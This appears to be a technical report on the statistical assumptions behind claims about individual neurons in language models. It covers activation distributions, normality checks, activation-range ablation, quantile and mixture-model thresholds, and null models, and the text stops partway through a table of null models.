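# Validating the statistical assumptions behind claims about individual neurons

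## What neuron analysis claims and what it assumes

Neuron analysis is a branch of interpretability research, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. Researchers record the values of individual neurons on many inputs, or overwrite those values, and draw conclusions about what the neurons do. The conclusions range from modest (a neuron's value is higher on French text) to ambitious (a handful of neurons produces a model's false statements). All of them rest on assumptions about how the values are distributed, how the researchers sampled the inputs, and what researchers can infer from overwriting the values.

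### The neuron and its activation

A language model of the transformer type splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, which successive layers update. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token separately. A neuron is usually one unit of the MLP. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write its activation, the value it takes on one token, as

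$$a_j = \sigma(\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_j)$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the normalised hidden state, $\mathbf{w}_j$ and $b_j$ are the neuron's learned input weights and bias, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. The sum inside the brackets is the pre-activation. GPT-2 uses a function called GELU, which multiplies the pre-activation by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it, so that a pre-activation of 2 becomes 1.95 and a pre-activation of −1 becomes −0.16. The MLP then multiplies each activation by that neuron's output weights and adds the results to the hidden state.

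Newer models such as Llama and Qwen use a gated MLP. The layer multiplies the hidden state by two sets of input weights, passes one of the results (the gate) through $\sigma$, and then multiplies the two together. Papers differ on which number they call the activation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) uses the product, while *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) uses the gate value alone. If the gate value is 0.5 and the other factor is −4, the activation is −2 under the first convention and 0.5 under the second. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) defines a neuron as having "fired" when its activation is positive, so the neuron in this example fired under the second convention but not under the first.

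Some papers use "neuron" for a coordinate of the hidden state itself, as *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) does for the 768 coordinates of the multilingual model M-BERT. The distinction matters because $\sigma$ acts on each MLP unit separately, and nothing comparable acts on the hidden state. In principle, one could rotate the hidden state's coordinate system and adjust the surrounding weights to match, and the model would have entirely different coordinates but identical outputs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls the MLP's coordinates a privileged basis for this reason and typically reserves "neuron" for them. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that, for an idealised class of networks, two hidden states can be exact linear transformations of each other without sharing a single coordinate.

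Real networks depart a little from the ideal. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched each hidden-state coordinate of one model to its best-correlated coordinate in another, then repeated the matching after a random rotation. The correlation on held-out sentences averaged 0.27 before rotation and 0.25 after it, a tiny gap that had the same sign in all 12 pairs of models. A rotation fitted to improve the match gave a much higher correlation than either. A hidden-state coordinate is therefore slightly more meaningful than a random direction but much less meaningful than the best direction available. The choice of unit also changes how compact a finding looks. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for circuits, which are sets of components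 that together carry a behaviour. Circuits built from MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from the coordinates of the MLP's output.

Even in the MLP, many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. Elhage and colleagues thought that neurons representing a single concept were rare in large language models. They proposed superposition as an explanation, in which a network can represent more features than it has neurons by storing each feature as a direction across many neurons and tolerating some interference. Their toy network fitted five features into two dimensions once each feature was absent from 90% of inputs. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other causes of polysemanticity, the simplest being features that are fully separate from each other but don't line up with the neurons.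 Whatever the cause, a correct description of one concept a neuron responds to leaves out the others, and an intervention on the neuron aimed at one concept disturbs them all.

### Five procedures

The simplest way to interpret a neuron is to read the inputs that activate it most. An analyst runs a probing dataset (the inputs chosen for describing the neuron) through the network, sorts the inputs by activation, and looks for a common theme among the top ones. A language model can do this last step. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers used GPT-4 to write descriptions of neurons in the much smaller GPT-2, such as "this neuron activates for military related words". Such work often assumes that every neuron responds to something distinctive and that every concept the language model generates is accurate. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) identifies both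 assumptions as weak points. Reading only the top inputs also misses those with moderate activations, where a polysemantic neuron may respond to something else.

Other methods start from a labelled concept and measure how well a neuron matches it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) reduces 19 earlier methods to one scheme, in which a score compares the neuron's activations with the presence of the concept across the same inputs. Many scores need a detection threshold, above which the neuron counts as active. Intersection over union, for instance, is the number of inputs where the neuron is active and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these holds. Oikarinen and colleagues add that the inputs used for scoring should not overlap with those used to produce the description.

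A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property from activations. To rank neurons, one can train a linear probe and sort by the size of its weights, or train a probe that treats each coordinate as normally distributed and add the most informative coordinate at every step. Antverg and Belinkov compared both methods with a ranking that needs no probe, based on the difference between a coordinate's mean values under different labels. They found that the quality of a ranking is easy to confuse with the quality of the probe. In some of their 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer, one probe with a deliberately bad ranking beat another probe with its supposedly best ranking. In other combinations, few or none of the informative coordinates were normally distributed, and the probe that assumed normality sometimes did worse than always guessing the most common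 label. Ranking by differences in means can also mislead. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) recounts, a few hidden-state coordinates take values far larger than the rest, and these can rank higher by raw difference just because of their scale.

Researchers also correlate neurons across models, reasoning that a neuron found in several separately trained networks is less likely to be an accident of one of them. Gurnee and colleagues took five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights, recorded activations on 100 million tokens, and searched the other models for each neuron's closest match. The best match among tens of thousands of candidates will look good by chance, so they subtracted the best correlation found when random mixtures of neurons replaced the real ones. Those mixtures are a null model, a system built to lack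 the claimed effect. Between 1% and 5% of neurons passed their cut-off of 0.5, which they say has no principled basis.

The remaining procedure changes the network. Ablation replaces a neuron's activation with an uninformative value and measures what happens to the output. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) sets the activation to zero, which deletes the neuron's contribution to the MLP's output. Arora and colleagues use the neuron's mean over a dataset. Yavuz also tries resampling, which uses the activation from a different, arbitrarily chosen prompt. Activation patching uses the activation from a prompt that the researcher picks because it differs in a known way. The choice of replacement value matters because zero is a natural "off" value only for a neuron whose activation is usually near zero. If a neuron's activation is near 2.5 on every input, setting it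 to zero puts the neuron in an unusual state.

### Four claims of rising strength

The weakest claim is that a neuron predicts a property, meaning that its activation lets us guess better than chance whether the input has the property. Probes and correlations are enough to establish this, but they don't show whether the network uses the information. Antverg and Belinkov found that the information a model encoded and the information it used overlapped but were not the same. When they modified the top-ranked coordinates and measured the effect on the model's predictions, their probe-free ranking had picked more of the coordinates that the model used, even though it had not excelled in the probing test.

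If a concept describes a neuron, it should predict the neuron's activation on inputs in general, not just those in one dataset. Activation should be high where the concept is present and low where it is absent. For example, a neuron might be equally active on medical and legal text and silent on recipes. In a dataset of only medical papers and recipes, its activation would perfectly predict which texts are medical, but calling it a "medicine neuron" would be wrong because it also responds to legal text.

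Testing the claim that a neuron affects the output requires an intervention, and the claim can be true even when both weaker claims are false. Yavuz gave a small Qwen3 model ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, and zeroed 12 selected neurons. The score margin between the right and wrong options fell by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. However, the selected neurons' activations barely varied between questions, with a typical deviation of 0.12 against a typical magnitude of 2.53. Replacing them with values from other questions did not change the answers. The model's answer depended on these neurons, but they carried no detectable information about which capital was correct. This is a pilot study by a single author, but ten questions are enough for a counterexample.

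The strongest is the localisation claim, that particular neurons, and not others that would serve as well, carry a behaviour. Reports of "hallucination neurons" responsible for a model's false answers belong here if they mean that the behaviour resides in those units. Arora and colleagues use two measures that bear on it. Let $m$ be a score for the behaviour, $M$ the intact model, $C$ the model with everything outside the chosen set mean-ablated, and $\varnothing$ the model with everything ablated. Then

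$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

averaged over the data. If the score is 4 in the intact model, 0 with everything ablated and 3.6 with only the chosen neurons left working, faithfulness is 0.9. The companion measure, completeness, puts into the same formula the score of a model in which only the chosen set is ablated, and a good set brings it near 0. For subject–verb agreement about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both.

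Good values on both measures do not rule out a rival set of neurons. In a second experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, and patched in activations from the first step ("Who is the main character?"). Yavuz tested 32 combinations of question and model across three models. In 28 of them, patching 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer (Simba, in this example) to the correct one (Scar). In 17 of the 28, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to produce this effect. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), statisticians also have no consensus on how to assess whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalisable.

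### The statistics, on ten sentences

Suppose a neuron takes the values 9, 4 and 1 on three sentences about medicine, and 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 on seven sentences about other things. The mean over all ten is 2 and the standard deviation is 2.57.

Correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation between the activations and a label that is 1 for medicine and 0 otherwise is 0.68. Intersection over union depends on the detection threshold. If values of 2 or more count as active, the neuron is active on three sentences, two of them medical, and the score is 2/4 = 0.5. The score is 2/3 with a threshold of 4 and 1/3 with a threshold of 9.

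A result of 0.68 could arise by chance. The null hypothesis here is that the neuron's values have no connection with the labels. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as strong as the one observed. There are 120 ways to attach the label "medicine" to three of the ten sentences. With the real labels, the three medicine sentences have a total activation of 14, and 6 of the 120 labellings give a total of 14 or more, so p = 6/120 = 0.05. When there are too many labellings to list, the analyst draws some at random and adds 1 to both the numerator and the denominator. If 40 of 999 random labellings give a total at least as high as the real one, p = 41/1000. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this correction because it keeps the rate of false alarms at or below the chosen level.

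This p-value depends on a null hypothesis that treats the ten sentences as interchangeable apart from their subject. If the three medical sentences come from one article, they are closer to one observation than to three. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) bases its p-values on a different assumption, that the scores of different neurons for a concept are independent and identically distributed. Neurons in one layer receive the same hidden state, so that assumption also needs checking. Even if none of GPT-2 medium's 98,304 neurons had anything to do with medicine, a cut-off of 0.05 would still pass up to about 4,900 of them.

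The bootstrap estimates how much a result would change with a fresh sample. The analyst draws new samples from the data with replacement, recomputes the result each time, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. The three medical activations average 4.67 and have 27 equally likely resamples, from (1, 1, 1) to (9, 9, 9). Each extreme has a probability of 3.7%, more than the 2.5% that the interval may cut off at either end, so the interval for the mean runs from 1 to 9. Three sentences give almost no information about medical text in general, whatever the p-value. The analyst also has to resample the right unit. Yavuz resampled whole questions for most results, but resampled pairs of questions for the transfer tests without adjusting for pairs that share a question, which can make an interval too narrow.

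A quantile is the value at or below which a given share of the data lies. Nine of the ten activations are 4 or less, so the 0.9 quantile is 4. Many analysts instead set thresholds in standard deviations, which means guessing the quantile. Two standard deviations above the mean is 7.14 here. A normal distribution would put 2.3% of values above that, but one of the ten activations is above it. With only ten values from a normal distribution, at least one would be that high by chance about one time in five, but the same discrepancy over millions of tokens would mean the threshold is wrong.

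Skewness and kurtosis can help detect this problem early. They are the averages of the cubes (skewness) and fourth powers (kurtosis) of the values after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. A normal distribution has skewness 0 and kurtosis 3. The ten activations have skewness 1.95 and kurtosis 5.63, which reflect a long right tail, and 98% of the kurtosis comes from the single sentence with the value 9. Gurnee and colleagues found pre-activations with skewness near 0 and kurtosis near 3 in most neurons that had no counterpart in other models, and much higher values in those that had one. The normal approximation is therefore least accurate for neurons with counterparts, which are the ones researchers most want to write about.

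### What each claim assumes

Most entries in the third column below are auxiliary statistics, which the analyst computes to test an assumption. A good value is not evidence for the finding itself.

| Claim | Assumption | Statistic that tests it | Usual consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neuron predicts a property | Distributional: activations are close to normal within each class | Skewness and kurtosis, class by class | Cut-offs in standard deviations pass the wrong share of inputs; probes that assume normality misrank neurons |
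| The neuron predicts a property | Sampling: inputs are independent, and the search covered few neurons | Permutation p-value that keeps related inputs together, corrected for the number of neurons searched | Some of the reported neurons are chance findings |
| A concept describes the neuron | Distributional: one threshold separates active from inactive | Match score at several thresholds | The description fits only the most active inputs |
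| A concept describes the neuron | Sampling: the probing dataset contains the concept, its absence and its near neighbours | Match score on fresh inputs from other sources, with a bootstrap interval | The description is too broad or too narrow, or covers one concept of several |
| The neuron affects the output | Causal: the replacement value leaves the model in a state that it reaches on ordinary inputs | Effect under zero, mean and resampling ablation, side by side | The effect reflects damage and not the loss of information |
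| The neuron affects the output | Causal: other components do not make up for the loss | Change in later components' contributions after the ablation | The measured effect understates the neuron's role |
| The behaviour resides in these neurons | Causal: no other set would serve as well | Effects of matched random sets and of non-overlapping subsets; faithfulness and completeness | The claim shrinks to "these neurons affect the output" |

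## Checking the shape of a neuron's activations

Analysts often assume a normal distribution without saying so, most commonly when they set a cut-off in standard deviations. If the cut-off is three standard deviations above the mean, they expect about one ordinary input in 740 to exceed it. They calculate activation ranges the same way, but on both sides of the mean, to find an interval that should contain nearly all of a neuron's activations for one concept. A t-test comparing a neuron's mean activation in two classes requires either normal activations within each class or enough data for the means to be nearly normal. Analysts can also model a neuron's ordinary activity as a normal distribution and treat any value far from its mean as improbable.

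Activations can safely be reported in standard deviations as long as nobody converts them into probabilities. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, measured how neurons in the code model OpenCoder-1.5B respond to elements of Python, such as the for loop, in units of each neuron's own standard deviation on ordinary code. A response of 2 means two standard deviations and doesn't imply a probability. To estimate the noise, Wilam generated the test prompts twice, with the same core constructs in different surrounding code, and compared the results. Wilam also measured the standard deviation separately for different kinds of token and different parts of the prompt, because a neuron's usual level and spread vary with both. Measuring it over broader groups picked out different neurons.

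### The checks in order

The analyst should start with a histogram that shows counts on a logarithmic scale. On a linear scale, the bars for the top 0.1% of values are too short to see, and a detection threshold often depends on those values. For an MLP neuron, the analyst should plot either the pre-activation or the activation, depending on which one the threshold applies to, because their distributions can have different shapes. GELU never returns less than about −0.17, so normally distributed pre-activations become activations with a hard lower bound and a right tail.

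A quantile plot (Q–Q plot) plots the neuron's sorted values against the values expected at the same ranks under a normal distribution. Normal data fall on a straight line, while heavy-tailed data bend away from it at the ends. Wang, Dong and Shang (2021), in *"Average" Approximates "First Principal Component"*, drew these plots for 11 of the 768 hidden-state coordinates of the language model BERT and found that all 11 matched a normal distribution well.

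Skewness and kurtosis quantify what the plots show. For $n$ independent values from a normal distribution, the standard errors are about $\sqrt{6/n}$ for skewness and $\sqrt{24/n}$ for kurtosis. With 2,000 values these are 0.05 and 0.11, so a kurtosis of 4 would be far outside the range expected by chance.

Papers calculate kurtosis differently. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) subtracts 3, so a value of 1 there is a value of 4 in this report. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) calculates kurtosis across all the hidden-state coordinates at one token, which detects coordinates that are much larger than the others. If one coordinate is near 100 on every token and the rest are near 0, this kurtosis is very large, even though each coordinate may be normally distributed across tokens.

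The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance compares the whole distribution with a normal one:

$$D = \max_x \left| F_n(x) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{x-m}{s}\right) \right|$$

Here $F_n(x)$ is the share of the neuron's values at or below $x$, $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of those values, and $\Phi$ is the same share for a standard normal distribution. Far into the upper tail, both shares are close to 1, so even a large relative difference between the two distributions' tails barely changes $D$.

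Kurtosis can miss a second peak, so checking for two peaks takes a separate test. Suppose 79% of a neuron's values cluster around 0 and 21% around 4, with a standard deviation of 1 in each cluster. The kurtosis is 3.0, the same as for a normal distribution, and only the skewness of 0.88 suggests that the distribution isn't normal. Hartigan's dip test measures the largest gap between the data's cumulative distribution and that of the closest one-peaked distribution. It needs a lot of data when the second peak is small. For example, if the second peak holds 1% of the values, the dip cannot exceed 0.01, because moving that 1% removes the peak.

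Some neurons have activation distributions with two peaks. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, use "neuron" for a coordinate of an attention block's output before the block applies its final weights. Most had a single peak at zero, but a minority did not, and one in RoBERTa had two peaks, neither at zero. They judged this from histograms, without a formal test. The mean activation of such a neuron can fall between the peaks, at a value the neuron seldom takes, and they propose ablating neurons by setting them to their most common value rather than their mean.

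The analyst then repeats the checks for each concept class, since t-tests and activation ranges assume normality within each class, not in the pooled data. If a neuron's activations are normally distributed around −2 in one class and around 2 in another, the pooled histogram has two peaks, but a t-test comparing the classes is still valid.

### NeuronLens and its activation ranges

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) ran most of these checks in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* and based a method called NeuronLens on the results. They propose that a polysemantic neuron may respond to different concepts at different levels of activation. If so, one could intervene on the neuron only when its activation is in the range for the target concept.

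By "neuron" they mean a hidden-state coordinate. They studied BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, and their concepts were mostly the class labels of text datasets: the topic of a news story (AG-News), the emotion in a message (Emotions) or the type of thing an encyclopedia entry describes (DBPedia-14). They recorded the hidden state in the penultimate layer at the token used for predicting the label. For each concept $c$ they ranked the coordinates by mean absolute activation and selected the top 30% in Llama and the top 50% in the other two models. Each selected coordinate $j$ received the range

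$$[\mu_{j,c} - 2.5\,\sigma_{j,c},\;\; \mu_{j,c} + 2.5\,\sigma_{j,c}]$$

where $\mu_{j,c}$ and $\sigma_{j,c}$ are its mean and standard deviation on texts of that class. A normal distribution has 98.76% of its values in this range. In the main experiment, they set the coordinate to zero whenever its value fell inside the range.

Their evidence for a normal shape was mostly averages over coordinates. Average skewness was close to 0, and average kurtosis was 3.2 to 4.0 in Llama and 3.0 to 3.9 in GPT-2, depending on the dataset. They also counted a coordinate as practically normal if its KS distance was below 0.1, and 94% to 100% of GPT-2's coordinates passed.

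They compared the ranges with zeroing the same coordinates on every input. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Model and dataset | Target class, always zeroed | Target class, zeroed in range | Other classes, always zeroed | Other classes, zeroed in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG-News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, Emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
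| Llama, AG-News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, Emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

The ranges did about as much damage to the target class and less to the others. In BERT, neither method reduced accuracy on the other classes, but the model's confidence on them fell less with the ranges. Llama's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 7.0 to about 8 with the ranges and to about 12 without them. However, GPT-2's confidence on the other AG-News classes fell further with the ranges (22 points) than without them (16 points).

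A gentler version scales down values inside the range instead of always zeroing them, with the largest reduction at the centre. For one DBPedia class in Llama, accuracy on the other classes fell by 22 points with this version. It fell by 55 points when Haider and colleagues replaced values inside the range with the coordinate's mean on general text, and by 69 when they made this replacement on every input, whether or not the value was in the range.

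The method is clearly more selective than zeroing a coordinate everywhere, but this doesn't confirm that the activations are normal. A range that covers nearly all of the target's activations and fewer of the other activations would give the same pattern whatever the shape of the distribution. Haider and colleagues also varied the width of the range in GPT-2. Damage to the target levelled off at about 2.4 standard deviations, which they took as consistent with a normal distribution. But a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and much heavier tails, also has 97% of its values within 2.5 standard deviations.

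In Llama, the distributions for different concepts weren't well separated either. On Emotions, 42% of the comparisons between two classes showed more than 75% overlap, and only 4% showed less than 25%. This overlap probably explains much of the damage to the other classes. The data also came only from texts that Llama had classified correctly, and leaving out its mistakes may have made the distributions look tidier than they are.

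### What a KS distance of 0.1 lets through

A Student t distribution is bell-shaped with heavier tails than a normal distribution, and how heavy they are depends on its degrees of freedom, $\nu$. With $\nu = 10$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{10/8} = 1.118$, so dividing by 1.118 gives unit variance. The kurtosis is $3 + 6/(\nu - 4) = 4$, at the top of the range of averages Haider and colleagues reported. The KS distance from a normal distribution is only 0.016, which easily satisfies their rule.

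The normal approximation gets worse as the cut-off gets stricter. Beyond two standard deviations in either direction, the t distribution has 4.9% of its values and the normal distribution has 4.6%. Beyond three, which is $3 \times 1.118 = 3.354$ on the original t scale, the t distribution has 0.73% against 0.27%, or 2.7 times as many. Beyond four, it has 0.119% against 0.0063%, about 19 times as many.

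The next table adds three shapes. "Two groups" is an equal mixture of normal distributions centred on −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. "Selective neuron" follows a normal distribution centred on 0 for 99% of inputs and one centred on 8 for the remaining 1%, each with a standard deviation of 1.

| Shape | Skewness | Kurtosis | KS distance | Beyond 3 SD, per million | Beyond 4 SD, per million |
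|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2,700 | 63 |
| Student t, 10 degrees of freedom | 0 | 4 | 0.016 | 7,300 | 1,200 |
| Laplace | 0 | 6 | 0.062 | 14,400 | 3,500 |
| Two groups | 0 | 1.7 | 0.099 | 1 | 0 |
| Selective neuron | 2.4 | 17.3 | 0.069 | 10,100 | 10,000 |

They all count as practically normal. Haider and colleagues argued that disconnected clusters in a concept's activations would be detectable from the share of coordinates that pass the rule. But these two groups are four standard deviations apart, with few values between them, and they still narrowly pass. An activation range for this neuron would cover the gap and include the activations of any other concept that lie there.

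Activations in real models have shapes like these. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) found that in Llama-3-8B, activations entering the attention and MLP blocks look roughly normal, while those inside the blocks look more like a Laplace distribution. *Learning from Students* (2024) fitted t distributions to the activations of three models and got 5.9 degrees of freedom for OPT-1B, 6.8 for BLOOM-560M and 4.5 for BLOOM-7B, all with heavier tails than the example. In OPT-1B, the KS distance from the data was 0.117 larger for the best-fitting normal distribution than for the best-fitting t, so the normal fit would have failed even the 0.1 rule.

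Summary statistics for a whole model don't show the shape of any one neuron's distribution. If every neuron's activations are normal with mean 0, but half the neurons have a standard deviation of 1 and half have a standard deviation of 3, the pooled values have a kurtosis of 4.9 even though no neuron is heavy-tailed.

### Sample size and averages

A significance test doesn't solve the problem, because its result depends on the sample size $n$. If the analyst fixes the mean and standard deviation in advance, the KS test rejects normality at the 5% level when $D$ exceeds about $1.36/\sqrt{n}$. If the analyst estimates them from the same data, the fitted curve lies closer to the data, so the threshold falls to about $0.89/\sqrt{n}$ (the Lilliefors correction).

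The t distribution above has a true distance of 0.016, and the corrected critical distance is 0.028 with 1,000 values and 0.0009 with a million. The same neuron would usually pass in the small sample and certainly fail in the large one. Both formulas also assume independent values, and tokens from one document are not independent, so the test rejects normality too readily on real text. Wang and colleagues skipped significance tests because, with over 200,000 values per coordinate, even a minor departure from normality could have led to a rejection.

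Haider and colleagues were therefore right to judge the size of the distance and not its p-value, but their limit of 0.1 was too loose. The corrected test would allow a distance of 0.1 with about 80 values, and only 0.02 with the 2,000 texts per class that they had for Llama. It is better to check the tail directly by counting the values beyond the cut-off the analyst means to use. A normal distribution puts about 1,350 values in a million more than three standard deviations above the mean. If the count is 3,700 in a million, as it would be for the t distribution, the false-alarm rate is 2.7 times what the analyst assumed.

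Averages over neurons can hide outliers. Wang and colleagues found an average kurtosis of 3.96 across BERT's coordinates, with a standard deviation of 3.38. Kurtosis can never be below 1, so a spread that wide means some coordinates must be far above the average. For example, 710 coordinates with a kurtosis of 3 and 58 with a kurtosis of 15.75 would give almost the same average and standard deviation. Someone who drew quantile plots for eleven randomly chosen coordinates would miss all 58 about 42% of the time.

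The GPT-2 results of Haider and colleagues have the same problem. Average kurtosis was almost identical in the first layer on AG-News (3.93) and in their main analysis of DBPedia (3.94), but 21% of coordinates failed the KS rule on AG-News and only 2% on DBPedia. Emotions had the most failures of the five datasets, even though its average kurtosis of 3.02 was the closest to the normal value of 3. Light-tailed and heavy-tailed coordinates can cancel out in an average. Skewness cancels even more easily. If half the coordinates had a skewness of 2 and the other half −2, the average would be 0. An analyst should report the share of neurons that fail each check, and always the values for the neurons that the claim is about.

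### When a heavy tail is the finding

A neuron that detects something rare should not look normal. If it takes one value on a share $p$ of inputs and another value on the rest, its kurtosis is

$$\frac{1 - 3p(1-p)}{p(1-p)}$$

which is 98 for a concept present in 1% of inputs and about 1,000 for one present in 0.1%. The selective neuron in the table gets a lower figure, 17.3, because its values also vary within each group. Selectivity would also explain the high skewness and kurtosis of the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues matched across models. Transforming the data to make them look normal, or clipping the extreme values, would remove the evidence of selectivity.

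*CRANE* (2026) uses kurtosis to search for language-specific neurons. It calculates a relevance score for each neuron on each input, then ranks neurons by how much more heavy-tailed their scores are in the target language than in others. The cut-off in this ranking limits how many neurons to intervene on, and doesn't define which neurons count as language-specific.

Ranking neurons by kurtosis can mislead because a single faulty value in 1,000 produces the same kurtosis as a concept present in 0.1% of inputs. To tell them apart, the analyst has to read the inputs that produced the tail values, recalculate kurtosis without the few largest values, and check whether the tail reappears on new text.

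Selectivity can also appear outside the right tail. Many methods for finding language neurons record only how often an activation is positive. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full distributions for seven languages and finds neurons whose activations on English are distinctive but negative. Replacing the activations of its English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B with their mean over the other languages raised the model's loss on English Wikipedia text by 1.47. Doing the same to the English neurons that the older criteria selected had no measurable effect.

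### What to use instead

The simplest replacement for a cut-off in standard deviations is an empirical quantile. A threshold at the 99.9th percentile of activations on a reference dataset passes 0.1% of inputs. Cutting off 0.62% of a concept's activations at each end leaves a range that holds 98.76% of them. If the values above the cut-off are independent, the relative error in the share passed is roughly one divided by the square root of their number. A 10% error therefore requires 100 values above the cut-off, or 100,000 in total for the 99.9th percentile. *TopK Language Models* (2025) sets its threshold at 70% of the 99.9th percentile of average activations per vocabulary token, which loses the main advantage of a quantile, that the share above the threshold is known in advance.

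Rank statistics depend only on the order of the activations. One of them, AUROC, is the probability that a random input with the concept has a higher activation than a random input without it, counting ties as half. For the ten sentences in the previous section, AUROC is 0.86. If the largest activation were 900 instead of 9, AUROC would stay the same, but the correlation would fall from 0.68 to 0.51. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) uses average precision, which ranks inputs from highest to lowest pre-activation, finds the share of inputs with the concept among those ranked down to each such input, and averages these shares. Average precision gives more weight to the top of the list, which suits neurons that respond to only part of a concept. If a neuron fires strongly on 10% of the inputs with the concept and responds to the rest as it does to inputs without the concept, AUROC is only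 0.55.

To compare whole distributions, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* uses the overlap coefficient, the area that two distributions share:

$$S = \int \min\big(p(v),\, q(v)\big)\,dv$$

$S$ is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for fully separate ones. It is 0.32 for two normal distributions with equal spread whose means are two standard deviations apart. The method selects neurons whose overlaps are in the lowest few percent of all overlaps calculated (1% in the main results), so the cut-off doesn't depend on the distributions being normal. Replacing the overlap with the KS distance between languages gave nearly the same set of neurons. The KS distance is better suited to comparing languages this way than to testing for normality, because the differences of interest are in the bulk of the distributions.

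Quantiles control how many inputs pass, but they don't find the boundary between active and inactive. In the selective neuron, a cut-off at the 99.9th percentile would miss 90% of the inputs that have the concept. A mixture model estimates the two groups and places the cut-off where an input is equally likely to belong to either:

$$0.99\,\varphi(x) = 0.01\,\varphi(x-8) \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = 4 + \frac{\ln 99}{8} = 4.57$$

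where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. This cut-off misses about 3 in 10,000 inputs with the concept and passes about 2 in a million without it. But a mixture model with two groups will always return two groups, and the second may simply be the tail of a single heavy-tailed one. The analyst should check that two groups predict held-out activations better than one heavy-tailed distribution, such as a Student t.

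Sometimes the required false-alarm rate is so low that too few values lie beyond the cut-off to count. The analyst can then fit a curve to the tail alone. A standard choice is the generalised Pareto distribution, which describes how far values go beyond a high starting point $u$:

$$P(X > u + y \mid X > u) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here $\beta$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the heaviness of the tail. Suppose 1% of activations exceed $u = 3$, with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\xi = 0.1$. The cut-off that passes one input in 100,000 is then 7.98. If $\xi$ is 0, which makes the tail exponential, the cut-off is 6.45. Since $\xi$ is hard to estimate from a few hundred values, the analyst should give the cut-off for both ends of the confidence interval for $\xi$.

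## Choosing the comparison that a finding must beat

An analyst who knows a cut-off's false-alarm rate knows how often ordinary inputs will exceed it, but not whether the finding behind it is real. To judge that, the analyst has to run the same analysis where the effect cannot exist and compare the scores.

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. Signals in parts of its brain appeared to predict the emotional situations, because the analysis didn't correct for the number of places it tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with a BERT model whose weights are all random. The experimenters ran 300 labelled sentences from IMDb film reviews through the model, averaged the hidden states over each sentence, and correlated the main patterns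 of variation in each layer (its principal components) with whether the sentence was positive or negative. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance. The experimenters deliberately left out the correction for many tests and expect that it would remove the correlations, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss.

Six null models are in common use, and each supports a different conclusion.

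| Null model | How to build it | What beating it shows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Reassign the labels among the inputs at random | The link between activations and labels isn't chance | An untrained network might have the same link |
| Random weights | Draw new weights for the whole architecture | The inputs and the architecture aren't enough to produce the finding | Which layer or neuron matters, and whether the model uses the information |
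| One block reinitialised | Draw new weights for one block and keep the rest | The finding depends on what that block learned | Later layers may fail only because their inputs are unfamiliar |
| Random rotation of a layer | Multiply the layer's activations by a random rotation matrix | Individual neurons matter, and not only the layer as a whole | What the neurons represent |
| Random neurons from the same layer | Repeat the analysis on equally many neurons with similar activity and weights | The selected neurons are unusual | Another selected set might do as well |
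| Earlier checkpoints | Use copies of the model saved during training | The finding grew later in training | An early copy may already have the effect, unless it dates from before the first training step |

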